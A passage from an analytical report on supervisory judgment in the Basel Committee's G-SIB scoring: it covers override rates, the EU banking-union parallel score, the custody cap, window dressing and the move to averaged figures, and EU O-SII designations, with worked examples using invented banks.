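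To turn this into a rate, one can count each bank on each year's list as a bank-year, which gives 356 bank-years from 2014 to 2025, the period for which the Committee's dashboard gives scores. The list had 30 banks in 2014 (American Banker, *Regulators Update Big Bank Capital Surcharge List*) and 30 again in 2017 (Fraile and Romero, *2017 G-SIBs list*, 2017). It fell to 29 in 2018, when the FSB dropped Nordea and Royal Bank of Scotland and restored BPCE (FSB, *2018 list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs)*, 2018). It had 30 banks from 2019 to 2022 and has had 29 since.

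There were six overrides in 356 bank-years, a rate of 1.7%. Excluding Nordea, whose case rests on a recalculated score, leaves two (0.6%). Adding all four possible cases to the six gives ten (2.8%). These counts are minimums because they include only mismatches that a published source points to. Recalculating every bank's score in every year might reveal more, most likely among the banking-union banks after 2022.

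Supervisors had no occasion to intervene in most of those bank-years, so a fairer comparison might be with banks close to a boundary. An exact count would require every bank's score, but if scores were spread evenly across the 100-point buckets, a fifth, or about 71 bank-years, would lie within 10 points of a boundary. Six overrides would equal about 8% of that number. The true number could be well above or below 71, because banks have a reason to keep their scores just below a boundary.

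But the known overrides don't look like close calls. Nordea was 12 points below the cutoff in 2018 and probably about as far below it in the years before, and UBS was 35 points short of the bucket it was placed in. In both cases, supervisors stepped in because they thought the score left out something substantial, and a small correction to the data would not have produced the same result. BNP Paribas's distance from the boundary in 2022 is missing.

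Judgment looks more important when measured against changes to the list. In 2022 and 2023 combined, banks joined the list, left it or moved between buckets nine times. Judgment accounts for two of these changes, those of BNP Paribas and UBS, and perhaps for UniCredit's as well. It also affected at least one bank on six of the twelve lists from 2014 to 2025, if one accepts the Nordea evidence.

Supervisors have used the power repeatedly since 2011, though for very few banks, in keeping with the rules. The identified overrides are mostly upward, and these concern individual banks whose importance the score apparently understated. The one identified downward override, and all the possible ones, come from the parallel score, which applies to a whole group of banks.

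### Decisions that leave no public trace

All these figures count overrides that succeeded, and BPCE shows how much such counts can miss. The group left the list in 2017 and returned in 2018. Euromoney's *G-Sib assessments questioned as BPCE put back in* attributed this to changes in the group's indicators. Nine fell in the data behind the 2017 list, and seven rose in the data behind the next one. Sam Theodore of Scope Ratings, a credit rating agency, did not dispute the calculations but objected to a framework that led so easily to a bank being either in or out. He thought it should perhaps take a longer view.

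Supervisors could have tried to take that longer view by using judgment to keep BPCE on the list for a year. They may have proposed this and failed to persuade the Committee, decided that the case was not exceptional, or never thought of it. The published result would be the same in each case. Nordea, however, stayed on that same 2017 list with a score below the cutoff. The two banks had different home supervisors, and quite possibly one asked for an override and the other didn't.

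Supervisors also make decisions that affect the score before anyone proposes an adjustment. National authorities check the data, and a bank and its supervisor may disagree about whether an asset belongs in Level 3. If the bank's score is near a boundary, the supervisor's decision could determine its bucket. An outsider would find no override, because the bucket would match the final score.

The reasons for known overrides are nearly as hard to find, except for the 2022 adjustment, where the FSB announced the policy behind it. There was no official explanation for Nordea, and for UBS the FSB offered only its general remark about changes in banks' activity. Risk.net's columnist accepted that the rules allowed supervisors to override Nordea's score but thought they should explain doing so. If the evidence includes confidential data, supervisors have a fair reason to withhold the figures for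 a bank like Nordea, but not to stay silent about UBS, where one sentence about the takeover would have been enough.

EU Regulation 1222/2014 requires national authorities that use judgment to designate a bank, or to move it to a higher bucket, to send a detailed statement of their reasons to the European Banking Authority, the EU agency that coordinates bank supervision. If Finansinspektionen used judgment to keep Nordea on the list while that rule was in force, the European Banking Authority should have a written statement explaining why.

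## The adjustment for banks in the European banking union

In May 2022 the Basel Committee agreed to treat as domestic part of the business that banks in the European banking union do across the union's internal borders. Foreign business raises a bank's score, so the change helps banks with large operations in other countries of the union. It is very probably why BNP Paribas was placed in a lower bucket that year. The Committee used supervisory judgment to make the change, although it could have amended the scoring method's two indicators of cross-jurisdictional activity instead.

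### How the Committee reached its decision

The Committee had put off the question of Europe's internal borders since 2011. After the Committee revised the scoring method in 2018, Risk.net reported in *EU infighting blocks Basel recognition of banking union* that the Committee had hinted it might treat the banking union as one jurisdiction. But the 19 countries in the union still had to settle their differences first.

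EU legislators then acted before the Committee did. In May 2019 they adopted Directive (EU) 2019/878, which introduced an additional score for European G-SIBs. Four of its five categories are the same as in the ordinary score, and the fifth leaves out a bank's activities across the countries of the banking union. National authorities may use this score to move a bank to a lower bucket, but not to take it off the list. The directive describes moving a bank down as supervisory judgment that takes into account the Single Resolution Mechanism, the banking union's system for winding up failed banks.

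But an EU directive can't change an international minimum. If France had used the additional score to lower a bank's requirement while the FSB kept that bank in the higher bucket, the bank could have held less capital than the Basel rules require. European authorities needed the Committee's agreement to avoid that.

The Committee announced a review of the matter on 9 November 2021. Two weeks later the FSB moved BNP Paribas up from bucket 2 to bucket 3, so the bank could now gain from the outcome. The Committee finished the review on 27 May 2022. In the press release announcing the adjustment, the Basel Committee (2022) left the details to the EU authorities.

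### The parallel score

The European Central Bank (ECB) supplied those details a month later. The ECB's *Governing Council statement on the treatment of the European banking union* (2022) sets out a calculation that amounts to this:

$$\text{parallel score} = S - 0.66 \times (S - D)$$

Here S is the bank's ordinary score, and D is the score it would have if all its exposures to counterparties in the banking union counted as domestic. The adjustment lowers S by 66% of the difference between the two. The ECB said the bank doesn't get the full difference because some elements of the union remained unfinished, but neither it nor the Committee gave a calculation for the 66%. The union's designers planned common supervision, resolution and deposit insurance. Only the first two existed in 2022, so an obvious guess is that the figure represents two parts out of three.

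Suppose a bank in the banking union has 6% each of the sample's cross-border claims and cross-border liabilities. About 44% of that business is with other countries in the union. The example uses the sample totals for the end of 2024 and assumes that union banks' cross-border business within the union makes up a tenth of each total. Amounts are in billions of euros.

| | Ordinary score | Union treated as domestic |
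|---|---|---|
| Bank's cross-border claims | 1,592 | 895 |
| Sample total of claims | 26,525 | 23,873 |
| Bank's cross-border liabilities | 1,307 | 735 |
| Sample total of liabilities | 21,778 | 19,600 |
| Cross-jurisdictional category score | 600 | 375 |
| Average score in the other four categories | 281.25 | 281.25 |
| Overall score | 345 | 300 |

The difference between the two overall scores is 45 points, and 66% of that is 29.7. The parallel score is therefore 315.3, which rounds to 315. This puts the bank in bucket 2, instead of bucket 3 under its ordinary score. If its risk-weighted assets are €800 billion, its extra capital requirement falls from €16 billion to €12 billion. Any percentage above about 35% would have moved this bank to bucket 2.

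The sample totals are smaller in the right-hand column because the ECB's formula also removes the union banks' internal business from them. This offsets part of the reduction; with the totals unchanged, D would have been 292.5. A bank therefore gains only if the union's share of its foreign business is larger than the share removed from the total, which is a tenth in this example. Santander, whose biggest foreign operations are in Britain and the Americas, has less to gain than a bank that expanded mainly into neighbouring countries. This helps explain why Risk.net found that BNP Paribas, ING and UniCredit accounted for most of the reduction in scores.

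Banks outside the union keep their ordinary scores, which supervisors calculate with the full sample totals. Their business with countries in the union still counts as foreign. An American bank's loan to an Italian company adds to its score in full, while a French bank gets the discount on the same loan.

Under limits set by the ECB, the adjustment can lower a bank by at most one bucket and can't take it off the list. A bank with an ordinary score of 135 and a parallel score of 120 therefore stays in bucket 1.

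The second limit in the 2022 agreement means that the parallel score cannot have taken UniCredit off the list in 2023, although the FSB's wording left that possibility open. The bank's ordinary score had most likely fallen below 130. Without UniCredit, the highest count of overrides from 2014 to 2025 falls from ten to nine.

### BNP Paribas from 2021 to 2026

The FSB's lists and BNP Paribas's own announcement of November 2026 give the bank's bucket but neither of its scores. The buckets still limit what the scores could have been.

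| List | Bucket | Ordinary score | Parallel score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3 | 330–429 | Not yet in use |
| 2022 | 2 | Very probably 330 or more | 329 or less |
| 2023, 2024, 2025 | 2 | Between 230 and 429 | 329 or less |
| 2026 | 3 | 330 or more | Very probably 330 or more |

The 2018 revision of the scoring method might instead explain BNP Paribas's fall to a lower bucket in 2022. The FSB noted that the 2022 list was the first to use the revised method, and a new formula can lower a bank's score even without a parallel score. China Construction Bank, which has no parallel score, also fell a bucket that year. But Risk.net found that one union bank saved capital through the carve-out, which would make little sense if BNP Paribas's ordinary score had already dropped below 330.

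The size of the reduction also makes this plausible. *EU carve-out halves BNP Paribas' cross-border G-Sib activity* (Mok, 2026) puts the reduction in the bank's cross-border activity at about half, close to the invented bank's 44%. If BNP Paribas also scores around 600 in the cross-jurisdictional category, the adjustment takes roughly 30 to 40 points off its overall score. Its ordinary score in 2022 would then have been between 330 and 370. This is a rough estimate, and the 2022 deduction may have differed from the one Mok reported four years later.

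The adjustment may also have kept BNP Paribas in bucket 2 for the next three years. But the bank's ordinary score may have fallen below 330 for some of that time, and the adjustment would then have made no difference to its bucket.

The adjustment cannot explain BNP Paribas's move back to bucket 3 in 2026, because it can only lower the score of a bank with so much business inside the union. The bank must have reached 330 even after the deduction, unless its ordinary score had risen to bucket 4. On the estimate above, its ordinary score was by then at least 360, so the adjustment had at most postponed the increase. This is consistent with the FSB's explanation that the year's bucket changes came mainly from changes in banks' own business.

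Deutsche Bank may also have benefited. Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment* reported that the bank moved down from bucket 2 to bucket 1 on the 2025 list. Because it is in the banking union, supervisors would have used its parallel score. If its ordinary score was still 230 or more, the move was another downward override, but the change of bucket alone doesn't show what that score was.

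The lower bucket reduced BNP Paribas's capital requirement by at most half a percentage point of risk-weighted assets, and the reduction will be smaller by 2027. France also imposes a buffer on BNP Paribas as an "other systemically important institution" (O-SII), a bank that matters to a member state or to the EU. Only the higher of the O-SII and G-SIB buffers applies. According to BNP Paribas, its O-SII buffer will be 1.75% from January 2027 and 2% from January 2028.

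| From January | G-SIB buffer | O-SII buffer | Buffer that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.5% | 1.75% | 1.75% |
| 2028 | 2% | 2% | 2% |

In 2028 the bank would have to meet the same 2% even if it had stayed in bucket 2. That year, the change of bucket affects only the leverage ratio requirement, where the G-SIB buffer counts separately, and raises it by a quarter of a percentage point.

### How the decision fits the written conditions

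Some features of the adjustment fit the Committee's conditions for using judgment well. Supervisors calculate the ordinary score first and adjust it afterwards, as the procedure requires. Other supervisors can check the result because it comes from figures banks report and a formula the ECB has published. The ECB also said that EU law would require publication of the adjusted scores. None of this was true of Nordea, and no authority has published the reasons for its place on the list.

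Rarity is harder to judge because it depends on whether one counts bucket changes or parallel scores. Only BNP Paribas is known to have changed bucket, but supervisors calculate a parallel score for every banking-union G-SIB every year. There were eight such banks on the 2022 list and there have been seven since, which makes 36 parallel scores over five lists. These banks make up about a quarter of the world's G-SIBs, which is difficult to reconcile with the Committee's statement that judgment was for exceptional cases.

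The adjustment is harder to reconcile with the bar on considering resolution frameworks. The Committee justified it by citing the banking union's progress, and a shared resolution system is a large part of that union. EU law is even more explicit, because it requires authorities to take the Single Resolution Mechanism into account.

One defence is that the Committee only changed which business counts as foreign. The score counts foreign business because it makes a failed bank harder to wind up, and that problem shrinks if a single authority handles the failure of a bank with branches in Paris, Milan and Brussels. On this view, supervisors noted that the union's resolution system covered all three countries and didn't assess how good it was.

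The 66% makes that defence hard to sustain. If the only question were whether the union counts as one jurisdiction, the bank would get all of the reduction or none of it. The ECB justified a figure in between by pointing to what the union still lacked. Someone had to judge how complete the union's institutions were and turn that judgment into a number, which is very close to what supervisors should not do under the principle.

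A home supervisor also needs a stronger justification for lowering its own bank's requirement than for raising it. The Committee wrote this rule for proposals about individual banks. In 2022 it approved a method for the whole group, and since then no supervisor has had to argue that a particular bank belongs in a lower bucket.

The Committee's announcement contains no evidence that a bank's failure does less damage to the world when more of its foreign business is inside the banking union. The Committee certainly took a long time, and it may have held the general case for the union to a high standard in private, but a sceptical member could reasonably have asked for such evidence. The hypothetical bank that sold its trading business would have had to show a contract and accounts to get the same relief.

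### The American objections

The Financial Services Forum, an association that includes all the American G-SIBs, objected soon after the announcement. Its first complaint was that the Committee had made a substantive change to the calculation through a press release, without publishing a proposal or asking for comments. The same press release covered principles on climate risk and a standard for cryptoassets, and the Committee had consulted on both. The Forum argued that a consultation would have let others propose changes that went beyond Europe.

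The Forum also objected that only European banks benefited. It expected the reply that its members lose nothing, since they are subject to a separate, stricter American surcharge, and answered that they compete with European banks everywhere, so a lower requirement for a European rival puts them at a further disadvantage. It said that the Federal Reserve, which sits on the Committee, must have known about the decision, and called on it to review the American surcharge.

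The Forum also argued that a banking union is not equivalent to a single federal government with the same property rights, laws and bankruptcy codes throughout. A loan from a French bank to a Greek company can still end up in a Greek court. The union's resolution authority doesn't take over every failed bank, and the rest go through insolvency under national law.

The European position is that integration changes what should count as cross-border. The ECB's statement doesn't answer the Forum directly, but it describes the adjustment as recognising the union's effect on banks' systemic footprints. A comparison with the United States helps the European case. A loan from a New York bank to a company in California is domestic under the Basel method because both are in one country. A bank in Paris that lends in Milan has the same supervisor and the same resolution authority in both places, so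 counting that loan exactly like one to Brazil ignores a real difference.

The Europeans seem to be at least partly right on this point. The Forum's remarks about national law show that the union is incomplete. That supports a discount below 100%, which 66% already is, but it doesn't show that the discount should be zero.

The complaint about competition is weaker. Risk.net's commentary *EU G-Sibs’ score win is political boost, but no panacea* describes the carve-out as a political gain for the banking union, but one that otherwise "produces little". One bank's surcharge fell by half a percentage point. American banks' higher requirements come mostly from American rules, and withdrawing the European adjustment would not lower any American bank's surcharge. Walker noted that Federal Reserve reforms could narrow the gap with the Basel surcharges.

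But the objection to the procedure is a good one, and the European reply strengthens it. If integration changes what counts as a foreign exposure, then the definition is out of date, and the usual remedy is to amend it after a consultation. The Committee's rules even committed it to reviewing developments in the banking union. The reply gives no reason for instead using a power meant for exceptional banks.

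Supervisors may have had practical reasons to prefer judgment. It was quicker, and it spared the Committee the general reopening of the method that the Forum openly wanted. It also left every other bank's score unchanged, which a simple amendment might not have done. Suppose the Committee had redefined the indicators for everyone and removed the union banks' internal business from the sample totals. If those totals shrank by a tenth, as in the example above, an American bank's cross-jurisdictional score of 400 would rise to 444. Its overall score would rise by about nine points although nothing about the bank had changed, and the Forum would have had stronger grounds for complaint.

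### Whether it is still judgment, and the 2026 consultation

Judgment in the ordinary sense requires someone to look at a case and decide it, as supervisors almost certainly did for UBS in 2023. Nobody has to make a comparable decision about BNP Paribas, because anyone with its data and the formula can work out its bucket. The ECB described the adjustment as mechanical.

The Committee approves the results each year and could drop the adjustment whenever its members agreed to, but that doesn't make each application of the adjustment a separate judgment. The same is true of the ordinary score, which the Committee can also amend.

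The adjustment is better described as a rule that the Committee adopted by using its power of judgment. The members exercised that judgment in May 2022, when they settled on 66% and the accompanying limits. Each later placement of BNP Paribas or Deutsche Bank follows from that decision, whether or not it differs from the ordinary result. A placement is formally an override when the assigned bucket departs from the score, but counting these placements would be misleading as a measure of how often supervisors examine a bank and conclude that its score is wrong. If they are excluded, every identified override moved a bank to a higher bucket.

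In March 2026, the Basel Committee announced, its oversight body of central bank governors and heads of supervision endorsed a review of the governance and transparency of the G-SIB method. Two months later the Basel Committee (2026) agreed to consult on whether to "embed" the treatment of the banking union in the G-SIB framework, with the stated aim of improving governance and transparency. These steps come close to accepting, four years later, the American complaint about how the rule was made.

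The Basel Committee published its consultation on the G-SIB method on 16 October 2026, and the process could make the adjustment a permanent part of the written rules. Mok said this could cement preferential treatment for European banks.

The Committee could write the adjustment into the framework without changing the ordinary score by copying the ECB's two steps into its rules. Supervisors would still calculate an ordinary score for every bank, along with a parallel score for union banks, and banks elsewhere would be unaffected. The Committee could instead redefine cross-border claims and liabilities in the formula itself, but it would then have to decide how to treat the sample totals. The example of the American bank shows why that decision would be contentious.

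Either version would remove the conflict with the conditions on judgment, because those conditions govern departures from the method and a written adjustment would be part of it. The Committee could then take the union's resolution system into account openly, as it does when it counts foreign business.

Writing the 66% into the rules would also make it harder to change quietly. If the EU agreed on common deposit insurance, its banks would have a case for the full reduction, which the Committee could currently grant through another agreement among its members, announced in another press release. The invented bank's parallel score would drop from 315 to 300, and its bucket would stay the same. But a bank with an ordinary score of 365 and the same 45-point difference would see its parallel score drop from 335 to 320, which would lower its capital requirement by half a percentage point of risk-weighted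 assets. If the percentage were in the rules, the Committee would have to propose an amendment first, and American banks could comment on it, which they had no chance to do in 2022.

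## Faults in the score that were corrected by changing the formula

The Committee used judgment for the banking union, but it changed the method to correct two other faults in the score. Banks that dominate services such as custody scored higher than the Committee intended, and banks that shrink around the reporting date score too low. Supervisors could have tried to correct both faults bank by bank.

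### The cap on substitutability

In 2013 the substitutability category had three indicators (custody, payments and underwriting), and each counted for a third of the category. A few banks dominate these services, especially custody. A large custodian can have 15% of the sample's custody business, while no bank has close to 15% of the sample's total exposures. Because the score averages market shares, a concentrated market can affect a bank's score much more than the category's 20% weight suggests.

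The Basel Committee noticed this after running the method on three years of data, for the ends of 2009 to 2011. In the July 2013 rules it announced a cap on the category, explaining that the category had a greater impact than intended on banks dominant in the three services. It set the cap at 500 points. The overall score is the average of five categories, so substitutability can now add at most 500 / 5 = 100 points:

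$$\text{overall score} = \frac{\text{sum of the other four categories} + \min(\text{substitutability},\ 500)}{5}$$

Suppose a custody bank has 18% of the sample's custody business, 6% of payments and 1% of underwriting. Its substitutability score is (1,800 + 600 + 100) / 3, or 833. Its scores in the other four categories average 90.

| | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Points from substitutability | 166.7 | 100 |
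| Points from the other four categories | 72 | 72 |
| Overall score | 239 | 172 |
| Bucket | 2 | 1 |

If the bank has €150 billion of risk-weighted assets, the cap lowers its extra capital requirement from €2.25 billion to €1.5 billion. The cap also stops growth in these services from raising the bank's score. If the bank doubled its custody business, its substitutability score would still count as 500. Substitutability alone can't make any bank a G-SIB, because it adds at most 100 points and the cutoff is 130. The cap doesn't affect other banks' scores, since the sample totals stay the same.

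The Committee did not name the banks that gained, but the FSB's lists suggest which ones may have. The most convincing case is BNY Mellon, an American bank whose main business is custody. It was in bucket 2 on the November 2012 list and in bucket 1 a year later, on the first list after the Committee announced the cap. State Street, the other big American custodian, was in bucket 1 both times, which doesn't show whether the cap kept it out of a higher bucket. Citigroup and Deutsche Bank, both large in payments, fell from bucket 4 to bucket 3. The cap may not explain all of these changes, because the 2012 buckets were provisional and, for the 2013 list, the Committee also used newer data, replaced the wholesale funding ratio and narrowed one of the complexity indicators.

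The Committee's justification is rather thin. It said that the category weighed more than it had intended, not that the failure of a dominant custodian would do less damage than the score implied. Clients of a bank with 18% of the market would have trouble moving their assets elsewhere quickly, which is what the category is meant to measure. In the change's favor, the assets belong to the clients, and a failed custodian's creditors can't normally claim them. There is also no obvious reason why 18% of custody should count as much as 18% of all bank exposures.

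In a footnote to the 2013 rules, the Committee committed to reconsidering the cap at the first three-year review and said that changes to the method might allow its removal. It proposed removing the cap in March 2017. But when it completed the review in July 2018, it kept the cap and instead changed the category by adding trading volume and halving the weight of underwriting.

Supervisory judgment was poorly suited to correcting this fault. A home supervisor would have had to ask every year for a lower requirement for its own bank, and a request to lower a requirement needs a stronger justification than one to raise it. The supervisor's knowledge of the bank would have helped little, because everyone agreed on how much custody business the bank had. The dispute was about how much that business should count, and the answer had to be the same for every custodian.

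### Shrinking for the reporting date

Window dressing is a different problem because it makes the figures that go into the score unrepresentative. The invented bank from the worked example scored 227 with €22,000 billion of over-the-counter derivatives at the end of the year. Suppose it normally holds €26,000 billion, but lets €4,000 billion of short-term contracts expire before the last two weeks of December and replaces them in January. On its normal holdings it would score 231 and be in bucket 2. Reducing its holdings for those two weeks therefore lowers its required capital by €3.5 billion.

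When some banks window-dress, other banks' scores rise, as the Basel Committee stressed in its consultation paper of 7 March 2024. If banks that together hold half of the sample's derivatives each cut their holdings by a fifth at the end of the year, the sample total falls by a tenth. A bank that keeps its €22,000 billion of derivatives then sees its score on that indicator rise from 307 to 341, and its overall score rises by about two points. If it was just below a bucket boundary, this could move it into a higher bucket.

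The Basel Committee called the practice unacceptable and described it as regulatory arbitrage that could disrupt financial markets. A bank that shrinks in December often does so by lending less in the repo market, so other firms may struggle to borrow there.

### The evidence and the industry's objection

Behn, Mangiante, Parisi and colleagues (2019), in the ECB working paper *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest*, found that systemically important banks cut a range of activities at the end of the year, and that the cuts were larger at banks with more to gain from a lower score. Balance sheets also contract in December for innocent reasons, such as clients trading less over the holidays, but a holiday lull would not obviously be larger at the banks with more to gain.

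Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik studied banks in the European Union in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* (2021), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee. BusinessLive's *Regulator takes action against big banks manipulating capital rules* (2024) reports the paper's estimate that up to 13 of these banks would have faced closer supervision and higher capital requirements without window dressing. Thirteen is an upper limit, but even half that number would be more than the three banks that supervisors are known to have moved by judgment since 2014.

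With the 2024 proposal, the Committee published its own study, *The G-SIB framework incentivises window-dressing behaviour* (2024), by Naylor, Corrias and Welz. They set out to establish how much of the contraction the G-SIB rules cause, using data from a quantitative impact study, in which banks supply figures so that the Committee can estimate the effects of its rules. According to Central Banking's *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*, they attributed around half of the observed contractions to window dressing by G-SIBs and found sizeable adjustments, especially in derivatives.

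In the *Joint Response to BCBS G-SIB Window Dressing Consultation* (2024), the derivatives association ISDA and two other financial trade bodies wrote that the focus on window dressing was "not founded on robust evidence". They called the behaviour "perceived" and "purported", and offered their comments as a way to improve the quality of data over the year.

The associations have an interest in the matter, since their members include banks subject to the surcharge. Their point about causes is fair, because if window dressing explains half of the contraction, something else explains the other half. All three studies also came from central banks or supervisory bodies. But three teams found the same behaviour, and its link with incentives is unlikely to be a coincidence. The evidence seems good enough to conclude that window dressing is common, but not to say how much of one bank's December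 contraction is deliberate.

The objection also weakens the case for averaging less than it might seem to, because an average is a better measure of a bank's importance even if nobody was trying to lower a score. A bank that is large for fifty weeks of the year and small for two could do as much damage as any other large bank if it failed in one of those fifty weeks, whatever its reason for shrinking.

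Window dressing also complicates the evidence that the G-SIB rules work. The Committee released a study of the rules' first decade on the same day as the proposal, and BusinessLive reported that it showed G-SIBs' role had shrunk in every category of systemic importance. If that finding relies on year-end figures, some of the decline may be temporary and reverse in January.

### From the 2024 proposal to the 2026 amendments

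The Basel Committee proposed replacing year-end values with averages over the financial year for ten of the thirteen indicators. The other three (payments, underwriting and trading volume) are already full-year totals, so two weeks of low activity barely change them. The Committee would also have used average exposures to choose the 75 largest banks in the sample.

It preferred daily averages but asked for views on averages of month-end and quarter-end values. The table shows how the choice would affect the invented bank, which normally holds €26,000 billion of derivatives. In the middle column, the bank cuts this to €22,000 billion for the last two weeks of the year. In the right-hand column, it does so at the end of every quarter. Everything else stays the same. Amounts are in billions of euros.

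| Figure used | Shrinks once a year | Shrinks every quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end value | 22,000 (score 227) | 22,000 (score 227) |
| Average of quarter-ends | 25,000 (score 230) | 22,000 (score 227) |
| Average of month-ends | 25,667 (score 231) | 24,667 (score 230) |
| Average of all days | 25,846 (score 231) | 25,385 (score 230) |

Any of the averages would put the bank in bucket 2 if it kept shrinking only in December. With quarter-end averages, though, it could get back to bucket 1 by shrinking at the end of every quarter. A bank can also lower a month-end average by shrinking at the end of every month. With daily averages, it benefits only in proportion to the time it spends smaller.

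Banks would still have submitted data once a year. They would have sent an average of their daily figures rather than the figures themselves, along with a month-end or quarter-end average as a check. The Committee accepted that some items, including Level 3 assets, are hard to value every day. It was willing to consider less frequent averages for these items, but warned that banks might then concentrate their window dressing on them. This is a serious concern for Level 3 assets because small amounts of them can change a bank's score.

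The Committee asked for comments on whether the higher averaging frequency should apply to all reporting banks, only to banks in the sample, or only to G-SIBs and banks close to the cutoff. The last option would cost smaller banks less, but the sample totals would then combine averages calculated at different frequencies.

Risk.net's *Basel war on window-dressing may smooth liquidity, at a price* noted that some national regulators had already acted. It predicted that the change would calm repo markets at year-end but might also reduce the balance-sheet capacity that banks offer. A bank that can no longer lower its score by withdrawing for two weeks has less reason to withdraw in December, but more reason to stay smaller all year.

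The Basel Committee published its final amendments on 16 October 2026, more than two and a half years after the proposal and alongside its consultation on the wider method. It had proposed to start on 1 January 2027, with the data for the end of 2026. The proposed start was by then eleven weeks away, and the year whose daily figures banks were supposed to average was mostly over.

The number of banks that have to report may also fall. Under the rules described in the 2024 paper, banks outside the sample must publish the thirteen indicators if their exposures exceed €200 billion. Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, calculated that a threshold of €350 billion would cut this group by 60%, which implies that it now has about 40 members. These banks' figures don't enter the sample totals, so no G-SIB's score would change. But the public would lose the data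 it needs to track a growing bank as it approaches the sample.

### Whether supervisors used judgment against window dressing

There is no public case of supervisors moving a bank to a higher bucket for window-dressing, though a rejected proposal to do so would not be public. Neither of the known upward overrides since 2014, for Nordea and UBS, appears to have been related to window-dressing.

The Basel Committee did plan to temporarily use judgment in this way. It proposed a transitional period from 1 January 2026 in which banks would report year-end values and, as best they could, averages. It expected supervisors to apply judgment where the two differed materially. But the Committee did not finalise the amendments until October 2026, after banks had reported their data for that November's list.

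The transitional plan is hard to reconcile with the principle that overrides should be rare. If window dressing is as widespread as the Committee believed, many banks would have had materially different figures. Some of these banks would not have window-dressed, and their year-end scores would have been too high. Their home supervisors would have had to meet the stricter standard for lowering a requirement, while the supervisors of banks that had window-dressed faced the lighter standard for raising one.

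The plan also shows that supervisors had lacked averages for the whole sample of banks. A supervisor who knew that its bank held 10% more derivatives on average than at the end of the year couldn't conclude from that alone that the score was too low, because the bank's share would be the same if every other bank also held 10% more. The Committee could get the averages only by changing what all banks report. Once it had them, it could calculate every bank's score properly and would hardly need judgment.

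### Amending the formula or overriding it

The main advantage of judgment over changing the formula is speed. Supervisors moved UBS up in the same year as the takeover, whereas the lists of 2024, 2025 and 2026 still used year-end figures even though the Committee had already proposed averaging. Since the Basel Committee's *G-SIB assessment methodology review process* (2021), amendments have not had to wait for a scheduled review, but the averaging change still took 31 months from proposal to final text. The cap was first used about four months after it was announced, but the Committee was revising the whole method at the time and the capital requirements had not yet taken effect.

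An override, however, quickly corrects only one bank's bucket, while window dressing distorts every bank's score. If supervisors had moved the invented bank back up to bucket 2, the sample total would still have included its understated derivatives figure of €22,000 billion, and its competitors' scores would have stayed slightly too high. Correcting those scores requires accurate data from the banks that window-dress, which is the best reason to prefer the amendment.

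Overrides would also have depended on which supervisors chose to act. One home authority might have reported its bank's December contraction to the Committee while another did not report a similar one, so two banks that behaved the same way would have held different amounts of capital. An amended formula treats such banks alike, but it can still favor some banks over others. The cap, for example, applies to every bank but only helps the few that exceed 500 points.

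Amending the formula and overriding a bank's score also require different evidence. To amend the formula, the Committee had to show that year-end figures were unreliable in general, and an estimate that half of the contraction was window dressing was enough. To override a score, it would have needed documented and verifiable information about a particular bank. That bank could have replied that its contraction belonged to the other half, because its own clients stop trading in December. Supervisors might have answered that the reason doesn't matter, but they would then have been applying a general rule about averages to a single bank.

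Consultation let the industry dispute the Committee's evidence in public, and the Committee promised to publish the comments. Outsiders have no similar way to dispute a proposed override. But consultation can also help banks keep a rule that suits them. In 2017 the Committee consulted on removing the cap but then left it in place, and the banks above 500 points still benefit.

Averaging may even create new cases in which supervisors have to use judgment. UBS completed its takeover of Credit Suisse in June 2023, and its figures for the end of that year included the whole combined bank. An average over 2023 would have included Credit Suisse's business for only about half the year, unless the reporting instructions provided for mergers. The score would then have understated the combined bank's importance for a second year, and supervisors would have needed another override if the shortfall had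 put the bank in a lower bucket.

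## Judgment in the European lists of domestically important banks

Overriding a G-SIB's score takes the agreement of other countries' supervisors, but EU law gives national authorities a similar power that each can use alone. Each member state designates its own O-SIIs, the banks that matter to that country or to the EU, and may add banks that score too low to qualify. The European Banking Authority's list for 2025 has 172 O-SIIs, with extra capital requirements ranging from 0.25% to 3% of risk-weighted assets (EBA, 2026).

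### The score and the second step

The EBA's 2014 guidelines set out a score much like the Basel one, except that it measures a bank's share of its own country's banking system. Four categories each count for a quarter of the score. Size is measured by total assets. Importance for the economy covers domestic payments and the deposits and loans of private customers. Complexity covers over-the-counter derivatives and foreign claims and liabilities, and interconnectedness covers debt securities and business with other financial firms.

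A bank that scores 350 or more is automatically an O-SII. A member state may instead set the threshold anywhere between 275 and 425 to suit its banking system. The scores in one country add up to 10,000, so at most 28 banks could reach 350, and far fewer do where a few large banks have most of the points.

In a second step, the authority may add banks that score below the threshold. When EBA published the criteria, it explained that authorities may do this only by using a closed list of optional indicators, and never for a bank below a second, much lower threshold. They can't use judgment to remove a bank that scores above the upper threshold. The Basel rules are less clear about removal, and they don't list permitted evidence, requiring only that others can verify it. EBA's later web page, *Other Systemically Important Institutions (O-SIIs)*, describes the second step more loosely, as relying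 on "other quantitative or qualitative factors".

Authorities must also give reasons. They report their decisions to the ECB and the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, on a form titled *Notification template for Article 131 of the Capital Requirements Directive (CRD)*. An authority that has used judgment must state which optional indicators it used, what the scores were, why those indicators matter in its country, and why they make the bank important. The Board publishes the form, though an authority can ask it to withhold parts to protect confidentiality or financial stability. The Basel Committee publishes nothing similar, so outsiders had to infer Nordea's override from a recalculated score.

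### How many banks owe their place to judgment

The EBA's announcement doesn't show how many of the 172 banks were added by judgment, but the national forms do. The table uses the forms submitted in 2025 by authorities in four countries: Germany (BaFin), Austria (the Financial Market Authority, or FMA), Luxembourg (the CSSF), and Malta (the Central Bank of Malta and the MFSA). It counts each banking group once per country, as the EBA does.

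| Country | Threshold | O-SIIs | By score | By judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 350 | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Austria | 275 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Luxembourg | 325 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Malta | 425 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Nine of these 32 banks (28%) are listed because of supervisory judgment, and eight of the nine are German. Even if no other member state had used judgment, these nine would make up about 5% of the EU list. By comparison, the identified overrides of G-SIB scores came to 1.7% of bank-years.

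A country's size is a poor guide to the length of its list. Banco de España designated four banks for 2026, fewer than Luxembourg did. A few large groups probably account for most of the points in Spain, which leaves few for other banks.

### Germany's second formula

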